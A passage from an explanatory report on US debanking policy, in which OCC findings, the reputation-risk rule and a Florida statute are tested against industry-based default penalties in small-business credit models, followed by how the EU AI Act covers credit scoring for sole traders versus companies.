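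The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, then examined nine of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Its preliminary findings, published in December 2025, were that all nine had made inappropriate distinctions between customers because of their lawful business between 2020 and 2023. They had restricted some industries or required extra approval before serving them. The industries included:

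- oil and gas exploration
- coal mining
- firearms
- private prisons
- tobacco and e-cigarettes
- adult entertainment
- digital assets

At least one bank had described such activities as legal but contrary to its values. The OCC published another report on the nine banks in October 2026.

Banks deny that they close accounts for political reasons. JPMorgan Chase denied it when the order came out, and welcomed the order as a chance to change the regulations. Banking associations blamed the regulators, arguing that banks want as many customers as possible but that vague rules and examiners' discretion had discouraged them from serving some.

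The government has accepted part of that complaint. A rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 bars bank regulators from criticising a bank, or pressing it to drop a customer, because of "reputation risk", meaning the danger that associating with a customer will look bad. The rule binds only the regulators, so a bank that refuses to lend to a gun shop because its managers fear bad publicity doesn't break it, though the bank may attract the OCC's attention under the executive order.

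The trades at the centre of this dispute are mostly different from those with the worst repayment records. Banks avoided coal mining and firearms at least partly to protect their reputations, whereas they are wary of trucking and home remodelling because the loans go bad. A penalty that a model learns from defaults isn't a political objection, so it seems to fall outside the order's definition of debanking.

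### Whether a sector's default rate is individualised

The order's general policy is broader than its definition, because a lender with no political motive could still fail to make an individualised, objective and risk-based decision. The order doesn't define those three terms, so what follows is inference.

A default rate calculated from past loans is objective in the ordinary sense, because two analysts with the same records would get the same figure. It is risk-based if it really helps to predict default. The penalty for pet groomers in the earlier example would not be risk-based, because it came from a few unlucky loans, even though the calculation involved no prejudice.

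The word "individualized" is hard to interpret. On a strict reading, the lender should judge each firm by its own circumstances and not by its sector's default rate, which describes other firms. Personal-service firms with adequate reserves would then have a strong complaint, because the lender assigned each of them a 12% chance of default when its actual chance was 5%.

But taken that far, the word would rule out most credit scoring, because models use data from other borrowers to set the weight of even the facts about an applicant's own accounts. Nothing in the order suggests that the government wanted to ban statistical lending, and banks would struggle to make small loans without it.

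Under a more workable reading, the test would be whether a sound firm in a penalised sector can still get a loan. In the earlier logistic regression, which has a weight of 0.5 for trucking, a trucker whose chance of default would otherwise be 6% gets a score of 9.5%, which is below the 10% cutoff, so the lender approves the loan. A written list of excluded industries would fail this test.

The table applies this reading to several ways of using business type.

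| What the lender does | Individualised | Objective | Risk-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses gun shops because managers disapprove of guns | No | No | No |
| Refuses all trucking firms because of their default rate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a tested trucking penalty to a score based on the firm's accounts | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a penalty for groomers based on a few chance defaults | Mostly | Yes | No |
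| Approves every firm with adequate cash reserves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The OCC's objection to extra approvals complicates this. Sending every trucking application to a senior loan officer treats the sector differently, but it is also how a bank would give each firm individual attention. The objection makes most sense if the bank added the step to discourage an industry it disliked, and less if it wanted to distinguish strong trucking firms from weak ones.

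A Florida statute that refers directly to business type requires financial institutions to base decisions on risk factors unique to each customer. It also forbids them to refuse someone because of a factor, including one related to the person's business sector, unless that factor is quantitative, impartial and risk-based. A well-tested default rate for trucking would probably meet that standard, but the "unique to each customer" requirement raises the same problem as the federal order.

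The debanking policy applies regardless of who owns the firms. If regulators adopted the stricter reading, the policy could protect group B's creditworthy hairdressers, even though federal agencies no longer recognise their disparate-impact claim. It would also protect group A's hairdressers, who lose loans for the same reason. The narrower reading, which looks only at political motives, would help neither group. Federal policy on both race and industry would then depend on the lender's intent, so it would not cover a model that penalises a trade by mistake.

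### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a "high-risk" use of AI only when the system evaluates natural persons, meaning human beings, not companies. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt. A high-risk system must meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight, and its developer must examine the training data for possible bias.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

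A model that scores only a limited company for a loan is outside the category. A sole trader is a natural person, and the law doesn't separate her business debts from her personal ones, so a model that scores her for a business loan is probably in the category, although the Act doesn't mention sole traders in this context. Many small companies also need a personal guarantee from the owner. If the lender uses AI to score the owner too, that part of the decision is probably covered.

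Two hairdressers with identical salons could therefore have different protection if one had set up a company and the other was a sole trader. The Act could help the sole trader if the lender's records for hair salons were poor, because she doesn't have to belong to a disadvantaged group to benefit from better data and human oversight. But the Act doesn't forbid the lender to use business type or require equal approval rates for hairdressers and accountants.
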